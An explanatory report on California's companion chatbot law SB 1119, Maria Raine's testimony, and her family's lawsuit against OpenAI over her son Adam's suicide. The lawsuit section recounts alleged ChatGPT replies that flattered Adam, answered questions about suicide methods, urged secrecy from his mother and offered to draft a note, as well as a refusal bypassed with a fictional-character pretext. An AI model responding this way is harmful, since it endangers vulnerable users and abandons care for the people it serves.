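# Maria Raine and California's companion chatbot law

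## What Maria Raine asked of California lawmakers in April 2026

Maria Raine is a licensed clinical social worker in Orange County, California. Her son Adam died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. She and her husband Matthew sued OpenAI that August. In April 2026 she went to Sacramento to support two matching bills on children and companion chatbots, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly. A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. SB 1119 became law later that year.

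### The news conference and the hearing

On Monday, April 20, Raine appeared at a news conference with the three lawmakers who wrote the bills, Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*, by Kate Wolffe of The Sacramento Bee, quotes Raine as saying "I was mortified as a mother and as a therapist" that the chatbot "knew he was suicidal with a plan" and that no one heard about it. Bauer-Kahan compared the chatbots to a faulty product, saying "we would recall anything that killed a few children."

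Reporters also asked the two women what they would say to parents. Bauer-Kahan talked about the benefits of the technology. Raine said she would not let a child near these products until people know they are safe. Her advice was stricter than the bills, which let children keep using chatbots under new rules.

That afternoon she testified twice before the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), shows that she spoke first for SB 903, a separate Padilla bill that would stop AI systems from acting as therapists without a licensed professional in charge. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, a psychologist who heads the California Behavioral Health Association, sat beside her. Speaking mostly as a clinician, Raine said that she screens clients for suicide risk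 before every session and has a legal and ethical duty to intervene when one of them discloses a plan. Adam had disclosed his plans for over a month to a machine that had no such duty. The committee's chair, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, let her run past the usual two minutes because, he said, "it's not a story that can be told in two minutes."

When SB 1119 came up next, she was the only lead witness in support, and she spoke more about Adam. He was the third of four children, a heavy reader and a Warriors fan who was thinking about medical school and psychiatry. He started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for geometry, Spanish grammar and the California driving rules. After his death, his parents searched his phone, expecting to find cyberbullying. Instead, they found thousands of conversations with ChatGPT in which, she said, it had gone from homework helper to confidant and then to "suicide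 coach."

Raine told the senators she wanted companies to prevent sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. She also wanted an end to the "relentless pursuit of engagement" that in her view had separated Adam from his family. She asked for crisis response protocols, parental controls, time limits, and a public system of incident reports so that the state would learn when a chatbot failed a child. She did not mention the bill's audits or its right to sue, which drew some of the sharpest objections from opponents.

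Those objections came from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. Both said they shared the goal of protecting children but opposed the bill unless it was amended. They called its definitions of psychological harm and sycophancy too vague to build a product around, and TechNet added that companies were still working out how to comply with SB 243, the state's 2025 companion chatbot law. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego also objected, but because it wanted a stricter bill, one that would ban chatbots that lead children to believe the chatbot is their friend. That is close to what Raine had just described. No AI company had taken a formal position, according to Wolffe, and OpenAI did not answer her request for comment.

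Cabaldon then told the room that as a teenager, after his mother died in a car accident, he had thought a great deal about ending his life. The encyclopedia at home was no help, so he would have had to ask a person, who would probably have tried to talk him out of it. He said that if today's chatbots had existed then, he would probably not be alive.

The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee passed the bill 7–0 (*Senate Committee Roll Calls*, 2026). Four senators voted for it during the hearing, and the chair held the vote open for absent members. Two of the nine members, the Republicans Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote. Seyarto called what had happened to the Raines "abhorrent" but said the family could already seek redress in the courts. He would not support a new right to sue over loosely defined harms, which he expected to feed a "lawsuit mill."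 The unanimous count therefore overstates the agreement in the room, though nobody there disputed that the problem was real.

### How a homework tool becomes a companion

Raine's account centers on a change that may puzzle anyone who has used ChatGPT only for schoolwork. Some knowledge of how the software works makes her account easier to follow.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well. Then they train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. When a user sends a message, the software feeds the model as much of the conversation as fits. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software picks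 one and adds it to the end. These steps repeat until the reply is complete.

Several consequences of this matter for Adam's case. No person writes the reply, and normally no person reads it before the user does. Each reply builds on what came before, so a long exchange about despair shapes the next answer. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings can push a model towards sycophancy. A language model on its own cannot telephone a parent. An alert goes out only if the company has built a system that looks for signs of danger and acts on them.

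Older chatbots mostly handled customer service. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) explains that language models made human-like conversation possible, and companies began to market chatbots that users could form emotional relationships with. Some of these products act as a friend or romantic partner from the first message. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as tools that "simulate human connection" through algorithms that mimic speech.

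A general-purpose assistant can also end up as a companion, even if nobody sold it as one. A student who uses it for geometry can also confide in it at four in the morning, without switching products or deciding to look for a companion, and it replies just as quickly and patiently. If the service has persistent conversational memory, meaning that it uses earlier conversations in later ones, it can refer to last week's quarrel, and the user may come to feel known. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), an analysis of another chatbot bill that month, says that adaptive, sycophantic chatbots can create strong feelings of attachment and trust, particularly in vulnerable users, and can reinforce harmful beliefs.

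Raine told the committee that this happened to Adam within a few months. She read out a message in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend.

It is harder to say how common such attachment is. An announcement from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *Assemblymembers Bauer-Kahan and Wicks, and Senator Padilla, Introduce Legislation to Protect Children*, cited a finding by the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion and more than half use one regularly. These figures don't show how many teenagers come to depend on a chatbot the way Adam's mother says he did.

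### Her three claims

Raine made three claims about ChatGPT and her son that day. They require different kinds of evidence, and a legislature can do much more about some than others.

One of Raine's complaints was that the chatbot knew Adam was suicidal and nobody raised an alarm. This complaint depends on whether Adam's messages disclosed the danger plainly enough for a system to detect, and on what OpenAI had arranged to happen when one did. It doesn't require that a program that predicts text can literally know something. Raine said he disclosed a plan more than once, and that there was no call to emergency services and "no outreach to us as his parents." She also said that ChatGPT had discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have found in time.

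This is the claim a law can address most directly. A therapist's duty to act comes from law and professional rules, and a legislature can write a comparable duty for a company. The bills proposed only part of such a duty. They would require referrals to crisis services and an alert to a parent whose account the family had linked to the child's, but the lawmakers' announcement listed no duty to call emergency services. Parents would also need a reason to link the accounts. Raine testified that the dangers of ChatGPT "were not on our radar" because she and her husband thought it was a study tool, so an alert of that kind might well not have reached them.

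She also claimed that the chatbot brought up suicide almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Padilla gave the exact figure as 1,275 and, at a hearing the next day, attributed it to the family's complaint against OpenAI. A count of mentions includes both replies that urge a boy to call a suicide hotline and replies that encourage him to die. Chatbot replies also tend to be much longer than the messages that prompt them, which would raise the chatbot's share of mentions in almost any conversation. The content of the replies is better evidence than the total, and it is also what a law can regulate. The bills would have required companies to take measures against replies that encourage self-harm or discourage a child from seeking outside help. Limiting how often a chatbot may use the word "suicide" would be a poor rule because a good crisis response has to use it.

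Raine told the committee that her family believes Adam would never have become suicidal if he had not used ChatGPT. That statement, like the figure of almost 1,300, comes from her testimony on SB 903, though press coverage reported both in connection with the companion chatbot bills. Later that afternoon, she said without qualification, "OpenAI killed my son."

That is a claim about how one boy would have felt if his life had gone differently. No statute can settle it, and it belongs in the family's lawsuit, in which OpenAI denies liability. Lawmakers did not need to settle it, because if chatbots respond badly to children who are already suicidal, that alone is a reason to require a crisis protocol, whatever made them suicidal.

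The claim still affects how much of the bill a person should support. If the crisis was already under way and ChatGPT did not contribute to it, detection and referral matter most, and limits on a child's ordinary use look like a heavy burden for a small gain. But if months of flattering, always-available conversation helped to produce the crisis, limits on time, memory and sycophancy matter at least as much, because they apply long before anyone mentions suicide. Raine plainly holds the second view, and most of what she asked for follows from it.

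### What the bills proposed that day

As they stood on April 20, SB 1119 and AB 2023 would have required operators, the companies that make companion chatbots available in California, to take measures to stop their products from encouraging self-harm, engaging in obscene behavior, steering children away from outside help or producing excessively sycophantic replies. Default settings for children, which parents could change, would have turned off memory between conversations, blocked notifications during school and sleeping hours, and capped use at one hour per conversation and two hours per day. A parent with a linked account would have received an alert when the child's messages became particularly concerning. Operators would have had to assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits, with the findings going to the state attorney general. The attorney general would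 also have set up a public system for reporting incidents. A private right of action would have let people harmed by violations sue the operators.

### After April 20

Both bills had hearings the next day, and Raine testified at neither. At the Senate hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), Padilla spoke of the courage she had shown the day before. His witnesses for SB 1119 were a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, an AI accountability nonprofit, and Nichole Rocha of the advocacy group Children Now. Rocha was also the supporting witness for AB 2023 at the Assembly hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). At that hearing, Bauer-Kahan told Adam's story herself, described a photograph his mother had shown the authors, and passed on Raine's advice to parents. A release that week from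 the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, also mentions her testifying at only one hearing.

In 2025, before these bills existed, Adam's parents urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign AB 1064, a stricter bill on chatbots and children, as Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 243. The family was still campaigning in late August 2026, when a Sacramento station ran a report headlined *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (CBS News).

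After the Legislature's final votes on SB 1119, Maria and Matthew Raine said in a joint statement that companies had released companion chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections." The statement, which appeared in *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office, called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward." That is warm praise, but a step forward is less than what Maria Raine had wanted in April, which was proof that these products were safe before any child used them.

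Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Its authors had named it Adam's Law, after her son.

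## What the Raine family's lawsuit alleges and how OpenAI answers

Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after Adam's death. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), names three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and twenty employees and investors whose names the family did not yet know. In October the Raines filed a longer version, *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which makes the same seven claims but attributes worse motives to the company.

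The complaint is one side's account. Adam's parents had his chats and could quote from them, but their allegations about decisions inside OpenAI rest mostly on press reports, the company's published documents and what lawyers call "information and belief."

### Seven months of conversations

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, and the complaint describes his first weeks of use as ordinary. He asked about chemical symbols, the Hundred Years' War, college admissions and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medical school, in addition to the geometry and Spanish his mother later described to senators. By November he was also chatting about music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese fantasy comics. The family says the replies kept praising his curiosity and offering to continue.

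Late that fall he wrote that he felt lonely, anxious and without happiness, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more but, according to the Raines, did not suggest a mental health professional. When he wrote that he saw life as meaningless, it related his outlook to absurdism and existential nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that his family did. A philosophy tutor might have replied similarly, and it would be hard to identify the message where the conversation stopped being homework help.

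In December Adam wrote to ChatGPT that knowing suicide was possible calmed him when his anxiety got bad. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch." His parents say this exchange should have triggered every safety protocol OpenAI had. They allege that from January ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service.

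The complaint describes four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4, 2025. Adam told ChatGPT about them and said nobody else knew. After the second, he tried to get his mother to notice an injury, but she didn't. ChatGPT replied that he was not invisible to it. On March 27, after he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT replied that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

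Shortly before his death, Adam told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write them a letter. (The complaint gives two dates for this exchange, April 10 and five days before his death.) In the early hours of April 11, he sent a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT answered his technical questions about them. His mother found him a few hours later.

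### How the product allegedly failed

The Raines argue that ChatGPT did all this because of how OpenAI had designed it. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The Raines point first to a rule in it to "assume best intentions," and to another that, they say, forbade ChatGPT to ask users what they intended. A question about suicide can come from a novelist, a nurse or a boy in danger. Under these rules, as the Raines read them, ChatGPT had to assume an innocent purpose and could not check. They allege that it made this assumption anew with each message, whatever Adam had already disclosed.

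ChatGPT also had a persistent memory of conversations, which OpenAI switched on by default and Adam left on. According to the complaint, it saved that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline," among other details. Later replies drew on his tastes and beliefs, used phrases such as "I'm here for you," and validated much of what he wrote. He then confided more, which gave ChatGPT more to save and use. This loop is plausible, though it is strange that, on the family's account, the stored history made the replies more intimate but no more careful.

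The last part of the alleged failure is monitoring. A separate program, the family says, scored each message and picture for the probability that it contained self-harm content. The complaint gives these totals for September 2024 to April 2025:

| Item counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
| Adam's messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
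| Flagged messages scoring above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |

The Raines allege that these flags never stopped a conversation or triggered a warning to them. They point out that OpenAI did block other requests, such as those for the full text of a copyrighted book.

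The complaint leaves open how the family obtained the scores. The Raines sued before OpenAI had to hand over any internal records, and OpenAI offers the scoring program they cite, its Moderation API, to outside developers. Their lawyers may therefore have run Adam's saved chats through it after his death. It would be more damning if OpenAI's systems had produced the scores at the time, because the company would then have had warnings and failed to act on them, rather than only having the means to generate them.

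The monitoring system scored the final photograph 0% for self-harm risk. This makes it harder to argue that the system detected an emergency on the last night, but it supports the argument that the design was poor, since a program that assessed the photograph together with months of messages should have scored it far higher.

The best-supported part of the family's theory is that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, and the evidence for it comes from OpenAI. The family says the company's report on GPT-5, a later model, shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post, quoted in the amended complaint, acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." The post gave the example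 of a chatbot that at first points to a suicide hotline but many messages later gives an answer that violates its safeguards. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened with Adam, but the conversations his parents describe closely fit the pattern.

The amended complaint adds a history of OpenAI's rules on how ChatGPT should handle self-harm. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI's new Model Spec instructed it to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation." On February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines conclude that OpenAI deliberately removed protections to keep people engaged.

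The rules they reproduce don't go quite that far. The 2022 guideline covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not all conversation about suicide. The February 2025 rules still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm and should avoid normalizing harmful behavior. Many of the replies in the complaint broke those rules. The instruction to stay in the conversation is easier to criticize. A crisis counselor would stay too, but could also send for help, which ChatGPT could not do. The published rules can't settle the question of motive, but internal messages and testing records might.

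### What the family has to prove

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes the suits against OpenAI as applying old tort doctrines to a new situation. Four of the Raines' seven claims concern the product. They allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

Strict liability doesn't require proof that OpenAI was careless. For the design claim, the Raines must show that ChatGPT counts as a product, and either that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. They say ChatGPT fails both tests, and they offer the copyright refusals as evidence that a safer design was available. For the warning claim, they must show that OpenAI knew or could have known about a danger and didn't adequately warn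 of it. They must also show that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the harm. The Raines say they would have monitored or prevented Adam's use if they had been properly warned, which fits Maria Raine's later testimony that they thought ChatGPT was a study tool.

To win on negligence, the family must prove that OpenAI owed users like Adam a duty of reasonable care and that its conduct fell short of it. They say, for example, that the company cut GPT-4o's testing from months to a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event.

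The wrongful death claim is for the parents' own losses and requires a wrongful act or neglect that caused the death. The survival claim covers what Adam could have sued for had he lived, including his suffering before he died. The family also accuses OpenAI of unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law, including practicing psychology without a license. They want a refund of Adam's subscription and a court order requiring age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits. Milder versions of some of these demands appeared in the bills Maria Raine supported the following spring.

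TIME (2025) reported that the October amendment changed the family's claim from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The family's lawyers now have more to prove, because they must show that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them.

To recover for Adam's death, the Raines must prove that OpenAI's conduct caused it. Under California law, the conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. It need not be the only cause, but it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI has concentrated its defense on that last point.

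### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), the company called Adam's death a tragedy and wrote that a full reading of his chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT." OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

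The family's own filing supports both points to some degree. It quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since about age 11. The family also concedes that ChatGPT answered his most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out for help, but says the conversation then continued. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the earlier suicidal thoughts and repeated referrals prove, not whether they occurred. A vulnerable person can still be harmed, and the law generally doesn't excuse a defendant because the person it injured was already vulnerable. A suggestion to call a hotline also does less good if a later reply advises a boy not to confide in his mother.

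OpenAI also pointed to other people in Adam's life. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the company as writing that in his last days and weeks he told ChatGPT he had "repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted persons in his life." If he had, other people might also have noticed the danger. But this is Adam's own account, given to a chatbot during a crisis. Those people may remember it differently, and a court would need to hear from them.

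OpenAI also says Adam broke its terms of use. Gizmodo, drawing on an NBC News report, lists three alleged violations: using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for purposes related to suicide and self-harm, and getting around its safety measures. In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It also cites a clause in which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or factual information.

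The complaint gives some support to OpenAI's point about bypassing safeguards. In one exchange, ChatGPT at first resisted a question and gave crisis resources, then answered after Adam said he was asking for a fictional character. But the family says ChatGPT had suggested this kind of explanation to him earlier. The rest of OpenAI's argument is weaker. It was highly foreseeable that a distressed 16-year-old would break the terms of a product that millions of teenagers use, and OpenAI's own Model Spec had instructions for what to do when users talked about suicide. The clause on factual reliance has little to do with Adam's reliance on ChatGPT for company.

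OpenAI also objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats without enough context. The company said it had supplied the missing context and filed the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted only part of the transcripts kept sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. The family's position undercuts any suggestion that the Raines were trying to hide the full record.

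The context argument has some merit, though. The original complaint quotes at length from ChatGPT's last reply to Adam and breaks off with an ellipsis. The amended complaint quotes more of the reply, including a part the original left out, which asked him to talk before he did anything final. The family reasonably argues from the longer quotation that the chatbot kept him engaged when it should have directed him to real help. Still, the added words change how the message reads, and a jury should see all of it.

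### Did ChatGPT cause Adam's death?

The answer depends on which alternative one compares with what happened. When Maria Raine told senators that her family believes Adam would never have become suicidal without ChatGPT, she was comparing his life with one in which he never used it. His own statement about being 11 is strong evidence against that belief, unless he was mistaken or exaggerating.

The lawsuit can succeed on a narrower comparison. It can ask whether Adam, with the same history and troubles, would still have died on April 11 if ChatGPT had refused to discuss methods, encouraged him to tell his mother, and alerted someone when he described an attempt. The family has better evidence on this question. By his own account, he had lived with suicidal thoughts for about five years, and the complaint places his first attempt in March 2025, after months of heavy use. The timing alone is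 weak evidence, because suicide risk rises during adolescence anyway and he had recently lost a grandmother and a pet. The exchange of March 27 is stronger evidence, because he had just spoken to his mother about his mental health and was still looking for a way to be noticed when the replies steered him toward secrecy. If the full transcript confirms this, it is hard to see how those replies could have been harmless.

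The message counts are less useful than their prominence suggests. They can show how much Adam used ChatGPT, when suicide came up, and that there was something to detect. If the scores existed at the time, twenty-three messages scoring above 90% would have been enough to trigger even an alarm with a high threshold.

These figures don't establish whether talking to ChatGPT made Adam worse or whether he used it more because he was getting worse. Both could be true. The increase also doesn't establish that the conversations became darker. The amended complaint alleges that he went from "a few dozen" chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages with self-harm language rose tenfold. If a few dozen means about 30, his total use also rose tenfold, and the share concerning self-harm barely changed. That would not excuse ignoring twenty flagged messages a week, but it would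 leave open whether ChatGPT was drawing him toward the subject.

OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show when ChatGPT made the referrals, how it worded them, or what it wrote next. A hundred referrals in the early months and none in April would be very different from a hundred spread evenly to the end.

The family's timeline also limits how much they can attribute to the February 2025 rule change. They say Adam's use soared after it, but they also say that some of his messages were flagged in December and that ChatGPT was already answering questions about suicide methods in January. On that timeline, the change could have worsened the problem but not started it. His use before and after the May 2024 rules can't be compared, because he only became a regular user that September.

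Counting deaths among ChatGPT users also does little to show whether the product contributes to suicide. In a September 2025 interview quoted in the amended complaint, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He got that figure by multiplying the number of suicides worldwide by the share of people who use ChatGPT. Because so many people use it, many who die by suicide will have used it, whether it helps, harms or has no effect.

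The complete, dated transcripts would show whether the referrals became less frequent as conversations grew longer, and what ChatGPT wrote just before and after each attempt. OpenAI's logs would show whether any system scored Adam's messages at the time and whether any employee saw the results. Medical and school records, and the people Adam said he had approached, could help show how he was doing before September 2024.

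Engineers could also feed Adam's conversations into the same version of GPT-4o many times, with memory on and off and with different instructions, and compare the replies. That would test whether the features the family blames produced the answers he received. It would not show what Adam would have done with better answers, but psychiatrists can give an informed opinion on that, and in a civil case the jury only has to decide what is more likely than not.

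### Where the case stands

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order dated February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco County Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate the Raines' suit with eleven others. Coordination puts cases with common questions before one judge, but each plaintiff keeps its own claims and must prove its own facts. OpenAI supported the petition, and two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. The Raines had sued months before the others, and the order halted every case, including any further challenge to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over.

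By late that month, OpenAI expected the appointment within days and more suits to follow, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. The group had grown to 19 cases when the court named lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and to 33 by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, from late 2026, describes families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Raines appear to have no trial date yet, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused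 Adam's death.

Some of the other suits, like the Raines', are over a death, while others come from living users who say ChatGPT harmed their mental health. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers worked on the Raines' original complaint, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that on April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a related suit in state court was not reason enough to dismiss the case. The ruling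 was procedural and did not address causation. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued OpenAI and wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to people in the state.

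## How the bill got from a 2025 veto to the governor's signature

On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064. Legislators then wrote Adam's Law to go further than SB 243 without repeating what had led Newsom to veto AB 1064.

### One signature and one veto

SB 243, written by Senator Steve Padilla, took effect in 2026. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, SB 243 requires every operator to have a protocol for keeping its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled.

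SB 243 gave some extra protection to users an operator knew to be minors. The operator had to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It also had to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027 operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

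These rules probably wouldn't have done much for Adam Raine. OpenAI says ChatGPT already referred him to crisis resources many times, and SB 243 doesn't require anyone to notify a parent.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Newsom called that conduct "abhorrent" but wrote in his veto message that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He said teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

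The governor's reading of AB 1064 was reasonable. A developer can make harmful replies from a language model rare but can hardly guarantee that there will be none, so a company with millions of young users could foresee that some would get one. Supporters could answer that children shouldn't have a product with that flaw, which is how the law treats many toys. Bauer-Kahan wanted chatbots for children to be "safe by design." The two sides disagreed about whether a small, known risk of a terrible reply outweighed the benefits to everyone else.

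Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that several technology groups came round to SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064 after winning concessions. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's pediatricians then withdrew their support for SB 243, partly because it no longer required outside audits. The pediatricians feared that the weakened bill could "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not." Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the late changes.

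Opponents of AB 1064 reported roughly five times as much lobbying spending as supporters in the first half of 2025, according to state filings. Those totals cover each group's work on many bills and leave out the final months, when lobbying probably peaked. Among the opponents, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, each reported nearly $200,000. The Computer and Communications Industry Association reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups, reported $40,000. Among the supporters, Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 in three months on digital ads about California politics, over two dozen of which attacked AB 1064 as a threat to classrooms.

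Newsom's objection resembled the argument in those ads, but he could have reached the same view from the text of the bill, so the resemblance doesn't show that the ads or the lobbyists persuaded him.

Bauer-Kahan blamed OpenAI, among others, for the veto. In a release titled *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), her office pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced plans for mature content on ChatGPT less than 24 hours after Newsom's decision. The content was for verified adults, so the plans did not contradict anything OpenAI had said about children. But they depended on the company's ability to tell adults from children, which lawmakers had little reason yet to trust.

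### OpenAI's ballot measure

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined with OpenAI to propose a ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In California, a proposal with enough voter signatures goes on the ballot without the Legislature's approval. If voters pass it, lawmakers generally can't change it without another public vote, unless the measure allows them to. That is a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months, and it gives whoever drafts the measure a great deal of power.

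The measure covered age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations opposed its contents and how it came about. Their March 18 open letter was titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California." Children Now later told lawmakers that the measure had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. Business groups also preferred that the Legislature handle the issue. In a June letter about AB 2023, the parallel Assembly bill, CalChamber (2026) warned that ballot initiatives could limit input from lawmakers and interested groups.

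Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the ballot measure on hold, probably in part because of the criticism and in part because the Legislature was already at work. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had introduced SB 1119 and AB 2023 on February 17, a month before the open letter. According to the committee's analysis, the two bills built on the ballot measure's framework. OpenAI had therefore helped shape the starting point of Adam's Law well before it endorsed the bill.

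The partnership was odd. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told Stringer in *California Democrats push stronger 'guardrails' for kids using AI chatbots* that AI companions "are not safe for kids under the age of 18. Period." Yet both the measure and the bills would let children keep using them. Stringer reported that lawmakers had dropped AB 1064's requirement that companies prove their chatbots would not cause harm, to avoid another veto. The law Newsom eventually signed requires a company to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of harmful replies, so a single bad reply doesn't automatically break the law.

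### The votes

SB 1119 had to pass three committees in each house, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* shows the same for the Assembly bill, which started with the same text but went from the Assembly to the Senate.

| Stage | SB 1119 | AB 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy committee, first house | 7–0, April 20 | 13–2, April 21 |
| Judiciary committee, first house | 13–0, April 21 | no vote listed |
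| Appropriations committee, first house | 6–0, May 14 | 12–3, May 14 |
| Full first house | 39–0, May 19 | 66–8, May 26 |
| Judiciary committee, second house | 10–1, June 16 | 13–0, June 23 |
| Privacy committee, second house | 12–2, July 1 | 7–1, June 15 |
| Appropriations committee, second house | 11–1, August 13 | 6–1, August 13 |
| Full second house | passed August 31 | no vote |
| Senate agreement to Assembly changes | 39–0, August 31 | not needed |

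The two bills were probably most at risk in the Appropriations committees. These committees put bills that would cost the state money on a "suspense file" and decide on them in batches, often with little discussion, and many fail there. Both bills went on the file in each house and advanced each time.

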